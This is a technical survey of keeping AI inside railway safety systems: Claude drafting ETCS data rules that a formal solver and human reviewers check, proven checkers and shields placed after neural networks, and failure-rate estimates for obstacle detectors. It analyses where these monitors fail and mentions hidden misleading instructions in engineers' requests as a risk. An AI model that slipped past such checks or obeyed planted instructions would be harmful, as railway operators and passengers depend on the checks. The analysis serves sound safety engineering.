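The certification body Certifer approved the Data Solver as a T2 tool for SIL 4 systems (CLEARSY, *The safety-critical data validation tool is certified T2 SIL4*, 2021), and CLEARSY (2025) reported a renewal. Certifer had also assessed the data process for the La Milesse line and found that it met the standards, but BEA-TT rejected that conclusion. The solver's approval does not cover the rules that a project team gives it.

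### The ValidAItion pipeline

Writing a rule takes someone who understands both logic and signalling. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, report on ValidAItion, a CLEARSY research project in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, drafts the rules. The pipeline has five steps:

1. CLEARSY's ETCS simulator, which the company uses for training and testing, supplies the data. It stores each track layout and its equipment in a database.
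2. A converter turns the database into a track model made of edges (stretches of track between two nodes, such as sets of points), signals and balises. Balises are beacons between the rails that send messages to passing trains. Claude wrote much of the converter, and people reviewed it.
3. Claude helps to extract rules from four parts of the official ETCS specification. It then drafts them in logical form, together with small functions that fetch values from the track model.
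4. The Data Solver evaluates each rule and returns a pass, a failure with counterexamples, or "no data".
5. People review eight kinds of artefact along the way, including the match between specification clauses and rules, the rules themselves, the converted data and the counterexamples.

Each reviewer checks the work against a reference and has defined grounds for rejecting it. For example, a specialist in the B language compares a drafted rule with its clause in the specification and rejects the rule if it is stricter or looser. Another engineer compares the converted data with the original database. CLEARSY already required someone other than the author to review every rule, and the project extends this practice to the model's drafts. Lecomte and Germain describe a process in which AI drafts are accepted or rejected using a formal tool, and a person then confirms the result.

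### The five-metre rule

Balises are installed in groups, and two balises in a group must be at least 5 metres apart. The drafted rule covers pairs on the same edge. In ordinary notation, for all balises a and b:

a ≠ b ∧ group(a) = group(b) ∧ edge(a) = edge(b) ∧ pos(a) ≤ pos(b) ⟹ pos(b) − pos(a) ≥ 5 m

The condition on positions puts each pair in order, so that the solver need not check it in both directions.

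Suppose a group has balises at 120.0, 125.0 and 128.4 metres along one edge. The first and second are exactly 5 metres apart and the first and third are 8.4 metres apart, so both pairs pass. The second and third are 3.4 metres apart, so the solver reports that pair as a counterexample and the rule fails.

Small errors in a rule like this can make it useless. The solver multiplies distances by 100 to avoid decimals, so it compares 340 with 500. If the draft leaves the limit at 5, the faulty pair passes, and the rule rejects only balises less than 5 centimetres apart. Lecomte and Germain found unscaled values in early drafts of distance rules. Changing ≤ to < in the ordering condition would also let the worst possible violation pass, because two balises entered at the same position would no longer form a pair.

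The rule also does not compare balises on different edges, a gap the team acknowledges. For example, it does not check two balises 3 metres apart if one is 2 metres before the end of an edge and the other is 1 metre into the next. The team still has to write the rules that follow a path from one edge to another.

### Coverage and results

The specification yielded 147 rules, and the track model contains enough information to check 43 of them:

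| Kind of rule | Number | Checkable from the track model? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, this needs fuller decoding of the messages |
| Behaviour of the train's computer | 30 | No, this needs a model of that computer |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the procedures are not in the track data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, the encoding equipment and separate tests cover this |

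The team had written 22 of the 43, which is 15% of the full catalogue. It also had 60 rules for engineering practice and internal consistency, such as a ban on overlapping platforms, for a total of 82.

To test the first 42 rules, the team made a track layout with deliberate errors. In about five minutes the solver returned 28 passes, 7 failures and 7 "no data" results. Each failure matched a deliberate error, which is encouraging. However, the team chose errors it already knew about, and Lecomte and Germain do not say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate a false-negative rate. The only other run applied three rules to a single-track training scenario with six balises, and all three passed. The team was still preparing to run all 82 rules on its three simulator databases, none of which describes a customer's line.

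A "no data" result should not be counted as a pass, because a rule about every item of some kind is logically true when there are no such items. For example, one rule limits the length of loops, which are cables that transmit to trains along a stretch of track. In a layout without loops, no loop can break this rule, so a simple checker would report a pass. If a bug made the converter drop all the loops, every rule about loops would pass as well. Counting "no data" as a pass would have changed the test result to 35 passes out of 42, including seven rules that had not been checked against any data.

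Even a separate "no data" verdict misses some gaps, because it applies to a whole rule. If any group in the layout has two balises on the same edge, the five-metre rule can pass without checking a group that straddles two edges.

### Keeping the language model outside the certified part

Ter Beek and colleagues defend this division of labour for railways in general. They expect language models to draft requirements, suggest invariants and explain counterexamples, while formal tools check the results. An assessor can then inspect the proofs and counterexamples without certifying the model. They do not expect language models to run inside safety-critical railway equipment, because the models are too unpredictable. In their view, the supplier that signs the safety case remains responsible. Lecomte is an author of both works, so the history is not an independent endorsement of ValidAItion.

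If a language model suggests a false invariant for an interlocking, the prover will not accept it, so the source of an accepted invariant doesn't matter. Data rules lack this protection because the solver has nothing to check a rule against and will correctly evaluate a wrong one. A language model that drafts rules can therefore hide defects in much the same way as a faulty T2 tool, even though it stays outside the certified solver. Reviewers and tests on bad data have to provide the protection instead.

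The project has so far provided only limited evidence about that protection. Reviewers and tools caught drafts in which Claude confused positions along one edge with positions along the whole track, or called functions with the wrong number of inputs. In the one rejection that Lecomte and Germain describe in detail, the simulator refused to load a track scenario written by Claude because its digital fingerprint was missing. The simulator would have refused a safe scenario for the same reason, so the rejection shows little about whether the pipeline catches dangerous data.

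The review campaign was also unfinished, with no figures yet for how many drafts people rejected or how long reviewing took. It is unclear how many wrong rules remain, or whether the model saves any work overall. Ter Beek and colleagues cite evidence that people accept convincing output from language models even when it contains errors, and the checkers at La Milesse had missed a wrong number because it looked normal. ValidAItion avoids one weakness of the La Milesse process, since its reviewers must compare rules with the original specification instead of an intermediate file.

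Lecomte and Germain say the remaining risks include wrong rules, missing rules, changes in the model's abilities, and misleading instructions hidden in an engineer's request. Claude saw only public specifications and demonstration data, but customer projects would need a model running on private computers to keep their data confidential. Lecomte and Germain expect such a model to be weaker and to need more human review, but they have not measured how much more.

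They also propose letting engineers ask the model to change the data, such as a gradient. The solver would check the affected rules before the change took effect. On a real line, the model's output would then become part of the data that control trains, which fits the standard's description of a T3 tool. If the model changed a speed limit from 100 to 170 km/h, the edit would still satisfy the project's rule that speeds must be positive. To reject it, the solver would need a rule that ties each limit to the type of points, and a record of that type that did not come from the same edit.

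## A proven checker placed after a neural network

If a language model drafts a wrong data rule, reviewers have time to find the mistake before any train uses the data. A neural network that watches the line from a moving train produces new answers several times a second, too fast for anyone to review. One design therefore puts a checker, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects each answer, between the network and the brakes. When the checker rejects an answer, the train should fall back to a safe state, usually by stopping.

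### Finding and checking

The design depends on answers being easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,491 takes some searching, but anyone can check 47 × 53 with one multiplication, no matter where the answer came from. Negative answers are harder to check. No single multiplication can confirm that 2,503 has no such factors.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to self-driving cars. Its example is a laser scanner in falling snow, where many beams bounce off snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the beams return early will stop for snow, but raising the threshold to 90% makes it miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snowflakes solves this, but the filter is too complicated to verify easily.

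In certified control, the untrusted software filters the scanner's readings and gives the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of those readings. The readings are digitally signed so that the software cannot invent any. The checker tests that every selected point lies beyond the car's stopping distance and that the points cover the lane without large gaps. A beam that reached a distant point must have passed through empty air, so no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be closer than the selected points. If the software discards the points on a real obstacle, it leaves a hole in the coverage and the checker rejects the certificate.

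Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. When they made the filter discard the cables, the checker blocked the car. The checker had 32 lines of code, and the untrusted part had 2,162. They proved the 32 lines correct by hand and used a solver to confirm the geometric argument for rows of up to 100 points. The guarantee does not cover slanting obstacles or tall, very thin ones, and the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

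The condition for such a checker to carry the safety claim is

accept(y, x) ⟹ safe(y, w)

Here y is the network's output, x is the information the checker can trust, such as signed readings or a map, and w is the real situation. The implication must hold for every possible y and for every w in which the train is meant to run. If the same output and trusted information can occur in both a safe situation and a dangerous one, no checker can accept the output in the first and reject it in the second. The trusted information must therefore be sufficient to detect every dangerous output. Rejection must also be safe, which depends on what the train does when it has no accepted output.

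### CLEARSY's free-track controller

CLEARSY tested the design on free-track detection in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents the concept, and Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs in Vital Railway Systems*, published that December, describes developing the controller with the B method. It works in four steps:

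1. A neural network takes a picture from a front camera and proposes the path of the track ahead.
2. The controller looks for rails in the picture from a second camera. It uses ordinary edge detection, and only along the lines that the network proposed.
3. It tests whether the lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with no curve or slope sharper than a railway allows.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends that to the train, or sends zero if it has not confirmed a free track.

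The third step uses the geometry of a simple camera. Rails a distance G apart appear w pixels apart when they are Z metres away:

w = f × G / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. On straight, level track, w shrinks in a straight line from the bottom of the picture to the horizon. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), a set of tests for railway image recognition, relies on the same regularity to estimate the width of a track at any height in a picture. Two lines that converge too quickly or too slowly are not a track.

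With f = 2,000, the rails are 57 pixels apart at 50 metres, 14 at 200 metres and fewer than 6 at 500 metres. A measurement one pixel too small at 500 metres would make the controller calculate 605 metres. Henon acknowledges that the distances were inaccurate because the cameras had no zoom. The main safety property requires the reported distance to always be shorter than the real free distance, so a product would need a better lens or a large margin.

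Henon derives this property from four others: an accepted path is free track, the distance formulas are correct, the code implements them, and the hardware runs the code without corrupting it. Proof in B covers the code, the formulas are a matter of geometry, and the hardware property relies on a safety-grade computer. None of the four properties refers to the network, which reached about 90% accuracy after CLEARSY trained it on only 650 pictures from a train simulation game. If all four hold, the network's mistakes can only stop the train unnecessarily.

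### Well-formed paths that are not free

A proof about the code cannot establish whether an accepted path is free, because that depends on the physical world. Henon argues that nothing except free track "can look like 2 parallel lines separated by 1435mm" in front of a train. This argument can fail in at least two ways.

If the network proposes a neighbouring track instead of the train's own, the proposal can pass every geometric test, because both tracks have the same gauge, parallel rails and gentle curves. This can happen even while a wagon stands on the train's own track. The second camera does not help, since it shows the same neighbouring rails. At a set of points, the network might also choose the branch the train will not take. Henon mentions that multiple tracks need extra details but does not give them. The controller would probably need trusted information about the train's position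 and route, for example from the interlocking.

The other is an obstacle that leaves the rails visible. Suppose a person half a metre wide is standing midway between rails 1.435 metres apart, 100 metres from a camera mounted centrally 2.5 metres above the track. The rails converge in the picture, so the person's outline first touches them where they appear as close together as the person is wide, at 100 × 1.435 / 0.5, or 287 metres. A controller that tests only the two rails could therefore report 287 metres of free track with somebody standing at 100. It could also examine the ground between the rails, but it would then have to decide which patches of colour are ballast, shadow or a coat, which is the kind of problem the network was there to solve.

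CLEARSY's detector for the Ecotrain, a light rail shuttle, avoids part of this difficulty. According to CLEARSY (2026), a radar scans a section of track and the system compares the result with a reference image of the empty section, so it does not need a description of every obstacle. Each section needs its own reference image beforehand.

CLEARSY argues in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that the camera design can meet the highest safety standards because safety depends on the controller alone. This holds for the division of work between the neural network and the controller, but not yet for free-track detection, because of the gaps above. Henon calls the result a proof of concept, not a product, and Lecomte does not address full certification.

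The division could still help with the standards. CENELEC advises against AI at higher grades but makes no recommendation either way for "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. A supplier could try to place the network in that grade, but an assessor would then want evidence that the network cannot disturb the controller.

### The KI-LOK signal experiment

Automatic trains also have to read trackside signals on lines without ETCS. Europe's Rail's *D5.2* (2025) sets out four use cases for this. KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, studied the problem for a locomotive in a shunting yard, where staff sort and assemble trains. Hitachi Rail supplied the case study.

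The project's checker, described in *Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025), covers three signs. Each shows two half-discs, and only their tilt differs. Horizontal half-discs mean stop, while the other two tilts permit movement. A YOLOv8 network, a widely used object detector, finds a sign in the picture and names it. The checker then crops the picture to the sign, traces the outlines in it and looks for two shapes of similar size and angle. It accepts the sign if their tilt is within 18 degrees of the expected angle.

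On 45,472 artificial pictures, using three sizes of network, the checker reduced false detections from 30,619 to 2. It also rejected 20,675 of the 131,213 correct detections, or nearly 16%. Roßbach and Leuschel report that recall, the share of real signs found, fell from 0.71 to 0.66 for the smallest network. However, their calculation leaves the newly rejected signs out of the total. Including them lowers recall to 0.57.

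*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) connects the network and the checker to a B model of the yard. At each step, the simulation picks a video frame that matches the train's position and the state of the signals, and passes it to the network. It then moves the train (75% of the time) or changes something in the yard, such as a signal (25%). A run ends when a dangerous situation occurs or the train can go no further.

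The B model can also act as a shield, which blocks unsafe movements. It contains a map of the signals and ignores detections anywhere else. If the network reports nothing where the map has a signal, the shield stops the train. The team ran each combination 500 times, including a variant in which the checker accepted all stop signs without checking them.

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance travelled (model units) | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
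|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| No | All signs except stop | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none |
| No | All signs | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All signs except stop | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All signs | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

In every run without either safeguard, the network reported a stop sign that wasn't there. The train halted before reaching a real signal, which kept it safe but made it useless. Adding either safeguard removed the false stops and let the train keep moving, which exposed it to danger for the first time.

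### Why the extra safeguard did harm

Adding the checker to the shield reduced the number of safe runs from 414 to 315, a drop far too large to be chance. Gruteser and colleagues replayed individual runs and found a cause. The train approaches a signal that permits movement, the network detects it, the checker confirms the detection, and the shield lets the train proceed. Then the signal changes back to stop. The network detects this too, but the checker fails to confirm the stop sign and discards the detection. The shield no longer intervenes because the train already has a detection for that signal, so the train runs past the stop signal.

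Without the checker, the correct stop detection would have reached the controller. The variant that exempts stop signs supports this explanation, because the difference between its 80.4% and the shield's 82.8% could be due to chance. Almost all the harm therefore came from rejected stop signs.

In the laser example and in CLEARSY's controller, the vehicle may not proceed if the checker rejects the network's answer. In KI-LOK, when the checker rejected a correctly detected stop sign, the system treated it as no sign, which produced a false negative and left the earlier permission in force.

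The checker also cannot correct the network's false negatives, which probably caused many of the 86 unsafe runs with the shield alone. When the network reports nothing, the checker has no cut-out picture to examine. To confirm that there is no stop sign, it would have to search the whole picture, which is as hard as the network's original task. People who review AI output have the same problem. Bocault (2024) notes that if software looking for cracks in rails wrongly reports nothing, the human operator has no finding to question.

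The shield's map supplies part of the missing information, since it records where a signal stands but not what it shows. The shield can therefore require an answer at a known signal but cannot tell whether that answer is outdated. The project's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024), states that the shield reduces the effect of wrongly rejected signs by stopping the train at known signals. The experiment doesn't show this benefit, since the checker alone gave 316 safe runs and the checker with the shield gave 315.

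### What permission to move should require

One fix is to let permission expire, so that the train would brake unless it kept receiving a fresh, confirmed "proceed" until it passed the signal. A rejection would then be safe again. But the checker discards nearly 16% of correct detections, so the train would keep braking if it had to confirm every picture.

The rule could tolerate a few gaps by having the train brake only after, say, five unconfirmed pictures in a row. At ten pictures a second, this would delay braking by half a second when the signal really changes, or 3.5 metres at 25 km/h. If rejections were independent, all five pictures in a given run would be rejected about once in 10,000 times. Rejections are unlikely to be independent, though, because a dirty sign or an awkward camera angle affects every picture in the sequence. The rule would then stop the train at the same signal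 each day, and somebody would be tempted to loosen it.

Both sides of this trade-off need measuring. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor separately for the safety it adds and for its effect on the vehicle's mission, and concludes that a good monitor should add safety without reducing availability. KI-LOK's distance column serves the same purpose, because without it the setting with no safeguards would look like the best of the six.

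The experiment falls far short of supporting use in service. Even 500 safe runs out of 500 would show only that fewer than about 0.6% of runs are dangerous. If each run represented ten minutes of shunting, that would be a rate below 0.04 per hour, whereas SIL 4 requires a rate below 10⁻⁸. The pictures came from existing videos and did not respond to the train's movements, so the runs did not simulate real journeys. Leuschel and colleagues also did not train the network for top performance, partly because they wanted mistakes to study. A better network would improve the percentages, perhaps by a lot.

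The trusted parts need work too. Roßbach and Leuschel had not formally verified their checker, which depends on a large image-processing library that is also unverified. For reduced versions of the model, the team proved that the train stays out of danger if it moves only after recognising every signal, set of points and obstacle correctly. The full model had too many states for this proof. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, continued work on signal reading and obstacle detection in a project scheduled to end in May 2026. Its *TE06 Enabler 6* aims at technology readiness level 5 or 6, on a scale where 9 means proven in operation.

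Signs made of two half-discs are also an unusually easy case. Leuschel and colleagues see little promise in extending the checker to other signs and objects. They concluded that nobody can mathematically define correct detection for obstacles in general. They limited formal proof to the braking decisions around the network and relied on testing for the network itself.

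## Estimating how often a neural obstacle detector fails

A proof would guarantee that a detector never misses an obstacle. Testing lets a supplier claim, with a stated confidence, that dangerous misses occur less often than some rate λ per hour on lines like those used in the tests. Testing doesn't require anyone to define a person in pixels, because people can label each test picture. But railways ask for very low rates, which take a great deal of testing to show.

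### Three divided by the rate

The 3/T rule for the barrier motor follows from the chance of seeing no failure in T hours, which is e^(−λT) at a constant rate λ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3/λ (approximately)

| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours | One train running day and night | 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
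| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If engineers then retrain the network to remove the fault, the count, strictly speaking, restarts from zero, because the new network may fail somewhere else.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for T hours without failure, we should give it only about an even chance of surviving another T hours.

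Prior evidence can shorten the test, but only if it is strong. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that a detector fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and gives a 10% chance that the rate is 10⁻⁴. A detector with the worse rate would get through 50,000 hours without failure less than 1% of the time, so a clean test of that length practically rules it out. If the worse rate were 10⁻⁶, still ten times too high, the detector would pass the same test 95% of the time, and the assessor would still give that rate a chance of nearly 10%. The assessor therefore needs other evidence to rule out rates that are only moderately too high.

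For conventional software, an estimate of the failure rate can come from a proof or from years of service with similar products. A neural obstacle detector has little of either. Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that only some of the safety objectives set for driverless metros on protected track can carry over to an open line.

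### From pictures to hours

Once training has ended, a network of this kind gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains how it can still have a failure probability:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible pictures x. The term wrong(x) is 1 if the network misjudges x and 0 if it doesn't, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up in service. The randomness comes from what the camera happens to see, so the same network can have different failure rates on a line through forest and a line through a town, and its rate can change when a new school opens beside the track.

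Turning this into a rate per hour takes two more quantities:

hazard rate = obstacles met per hour × chance of missing an obstacle until it is too late to brake

The last factor depends on how misses cluster. A train at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 200 metres to stop. If its detector can recognise a person at 400 metres, it has 12 seconds to do so before the train must brake, which is 120 pictures at ten a second. With a 4% miss rate per picture and independent misses, it is practically impossible for the detector to miss the person in all 120. But if it misses the person because of a dark coat against dark ballast, it may do so in every picture, and the chance of a collision could be close to 4%.

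Pai works through a similar case for aircraft. A camera system warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign, and it may fail to do so at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. It has time for 12 pictures and confirms a sign when it detects one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. With a miss rate of 10% per picture and independent misses, the chance of that is

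Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵

This easily meets the target, so a network that is wrong one time in ten looks good enough. Pai accepts that successive pictures of one sign are not independent, and uses the formula only to set the requirement, leaving engineers to check the finished system on realistic sequences. That check is essential because if all the misses fell on the same 10% of signs, such as faded ones, the system would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Showing directly that the system meets the target would take 15,000 separate approaches without a failure, and a long video of one approach would count as little more than one.

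Published accuracy figures rarely help with this step. *RailVQA* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for automatic trains, criticises existing railway vision methods for often ignoring the limits on a train's motion. A detector that recognises every person at 150 metres would score perfectly on pictures taken at that distance, but the train above could not stop in time.

### An assessment for freight trains without staff

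*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) is the most complete attempt to calculate such a rate for a railway. It covers GoA 4 freight trains on open lines, with speed limited to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera detection on faster trains. The tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the least strict end of SIL 3. Gleirscher et al. justify this rate by the small number of people endangered when a freight train hits an obstacle.

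The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter compares their outputs and reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the outputs differ for long, the voter also reports a fault.

A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to the events that could cause it. The hazard here is a false negative, in which the module reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. This can happen if the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail together. The team requires SIL 4 development for all the conventional parts, so the tree leaves out their design faults and includes only hardware faults and obstacles that the recognition software misses.

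The team then builds a Markov model, which lists the module's states and the rates at which it moves between them. Each channel takes a picture, interprets it and sends the result to the voter, and any of these steps can fail. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that begin with an obstacle and end in "no obstacle" without a warning. The miss rates of the two channels stay in the result as variables, so anyone can insert better figures later.

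With a miss rate of 4% in each channel, the estimated failure probability is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. Gleirscher and colleagues report that sensor and voter faults play no significant role, so the result depends almost entirely on the two miss rates and on the assumption that the channels miss obstacles independently. The 4% is illustrative; they chose it because published reports suggested that neither kind of image recognition had achieved a rate below 2%.

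One module is not enough, so the full design has three, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The team assumes that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions such as dense fog, twice a day:

| Design | Calculation | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Two modules | 2/24 × 0.0016² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Twice too high |
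| Three modules | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |

The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module. This is an arithmetical error, which Peleska, Brüning and colleagues corrected in December 2023 in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Both papers give the same result for three modules.

On this basis Gleirscher and colleagues call the detector "already certifiable today", though not under the railway standards alone. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against faults left over from training. For the latter they rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets a safety case take them into account.

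The design would also stop trains very often, because any of the six channels can trigger the brakes. Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms on 2% of pictures as typical. If these were independent across channels, at least one of the six would raise a false alarm on 11% of the pictures of an empty track, or about once a second. A usable detector would have to filter alarms over time, and the calculation leaves out the effect of filtering on the miss rate. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, agreement between two out of three modules might suffice and would cause fewer needless stops.

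### Searching for obstacles the network does not know

A miss rate measured on a test set says little about a kind of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Gleirscher and colleagues look for such gaps with a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect at least one of every kind of coupon. For the six faces of a die the average is 14.7 rolls. If kind i turns up with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws is

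E = ∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx, with x from 0 to infinity

The coupons in this version of the coupon collector's problem are classes of obstacle pictures. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps reporting an obstacle. Testers draw random obstacle pictures until they have covered every known class. They then suppose that one more class exists, which the network misses and which turns up with probability pᵤ, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include it. If it does not appear in that many draws, they conclude that no such class exists.

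The conclusion holds only for classes with probability at least pᵤ. The chance that a hidden class with probability pᵤ does not appear in N draws is about e^(−N × pᵤ), so excluding it with 95% confidence takes about 3/pᵤ pictures. The coupon test therefore follows the same rule as failure-free hours. No number of draws can reveal an obstacle that is missing from the picture collection.

Peleska and colleagues estimate the testing effort for an invented example with ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together. They calculate that there would be 330 classes of wrong answers and that the test would need 450,000 pictures. A simpler test that ignores the classes would need about 370,000 pictures to measure the miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. They prefer the larger test because it also shows which parts of the network's behaviour the pictures have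 covered.

They conclude that any class still hidden after 450,000 pictures would make up at most 1 in 100,000 pictures, and call this acceptable, which it is if the other channels recognise the obstacle. Half of the pictures in the example show an obstacle, so the hidden class could make up 1 in 50,000 obstacles. If all six channels missed obstacles in this class, a train that met two obstacles a day would have a dangerous miss rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour from this class alone, which is 17 times the target.

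The team had tried its class-finding method only on a network that reads handwritten digits, because in 2023 it knew of no public dataset of real railway obstacles. It planned to start with OSDaR23, a set of railway sensor recordings published that year. *RailVQA* lists OSDaR23 among several such datasets now available. Peleska and colleagues expect that testers will still need many altered or artificial pictures to reach the required numbers, but altered versions of the same photograph are not independent samples.

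### When the channels miss the same obstacle

Suppose each of two channels misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now let a share β of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. With p for the miss rate of one channel, the joint rate is about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

For β = 5% this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the figure if failures were independent. Shared causes account for most of this, so reducing independent failures hardly helps.

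The three-module design is far more sensitive because calculating its failure rate involves multiplying more small numbers. The next table keeps each module's miss rate at 0.0016 and varies only the share of misses common to all three modules.

| Share of misses common to all three modules | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
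| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Just met |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times too high |
| 5% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 67 times too high |

At most about one module miss in 1,300 can be allowed to have a common cause. To show this by testing, engineers would need about 4,000 misses by one module, none shared by the other two. At 0.0016 misses per obstacle, that takes 2.5 million obstacles. A train that meets two obstacles a day would also need 30 million hours to meet that many, so the redundant design saves no testing. Butler and Finelli had already made this point about separately written programs, arguing that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates.

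Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether a module's two channels are independent. For each picture, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A χ² test, a standard check for whether two quantities vary together, then compares the two sets of marks. If they are related, engineers retrain or redesign the network. The paper reports no results from this test, which seems to measure the wrong thing. The marks ought to be related even when both channels work well, because both should rely on the pixels that show the person. Channels that rely on different parts of a picture could also still both miss the person in fog.

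Counting joint misses directly would be better. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently of the other, 370,000 obstacle pictures should contain about 590 joint misses, and a much larger number would show that the misses aren't independent. This works for two channels with high miss rates, but not for three modules, whose joint misses should occur only four times in a billion obstacles.

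There is also a general reason to expect dependence. Let θ be the chance that a channel misses a particular obstacle, which is high for some obstacles and low for others. If two channels find the same obstacles difficult, then even without any other connection between them the chance that both miss is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule is right only if the variance is zero, meaning every obstacle is equally hard. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles in ordinary conditions and 61% in light fog, and fog accounts for 5% of encounters. The average is still 4%, but two channels would both miss 1.9% of obstacles instead of the 0.16% the product rule gives. All six would miss 0.26%, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, which is worse than the published figure for a single module.

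The team expects the cameras to detect when fog or snow has made the picture useless, and the train then stops. But light fog, low sun or a dark coat leaves the picture looking normal, so this safeguard may not stop the train.

Using unlike channels is sensible because the obstacles that are hard for conventional image processing may differ from those that are hard for a network. The formula then contains the covariance of the two channels' difficulties instead of the variance. This covariance could be close to zero or even negative, but it has to be measured. Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest adding radar and laser scanners, which should share fewer causes of failure with a camera. For example, a coat's colour has little effect on radar. *N-Version Architectures for Railway Track Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, by Thomas and Jaß, combines three different networks that find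 the track in a picture, by voting either on the whole picture or pixel by pixel. The aim is to improve accuracy and to reveal errors through disagreements between the networks. Because all three networks receive the same picture, they all lack whatever the camera fails to capture.

### Rare conditions behind a good average

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still fail every time in one condition. If it misses 100 of the 100,000 obstacles in a test, its accuracy is 99.9%. But those 100 might be the test's only pictures of people crouching at night, in which case the detector missed every such person. On a line where track workers are out every night, such people might make up 5% of all encounters, and the miss rate there would be at least 5%, about 50 times the rate in the test. Testing on more pictures with the same mix of conditions would still give an accuracy of about 99.9%.

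Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, into many small parts, such as "adult standing on straight track in daylight" and "adult crouching at night in rain". Engineers would check that the training data represent each part and that the network performs well in it. This would expose the failure in the example, but it would require a lot of test data. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% in one part takes 3,000 obstacles without a miss, so 500 parts would need 1.5 million, many of them in conditions that are rare and hard to stage. Engineers would also have to think of each condition in advance. Thomas and Conrad expect the method to bring a network to roughly basic integrity, or perhaps a first safety integrity level, and the surrounding system would provide the rest of the protection.

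### Which rate is low enough?

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on the target, on which there is no agreement. Thomas and Conrad report proposals from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for different driving functions. The safe.trAIn project considers it appropriate for the system to fail 1% of the times it is needed. At two obstacles a day, this is 8 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, about 8,000 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues aim for. To test for this target, 300 independent encounters without a miss would be enough, compared with 2.5 million for the freight train.

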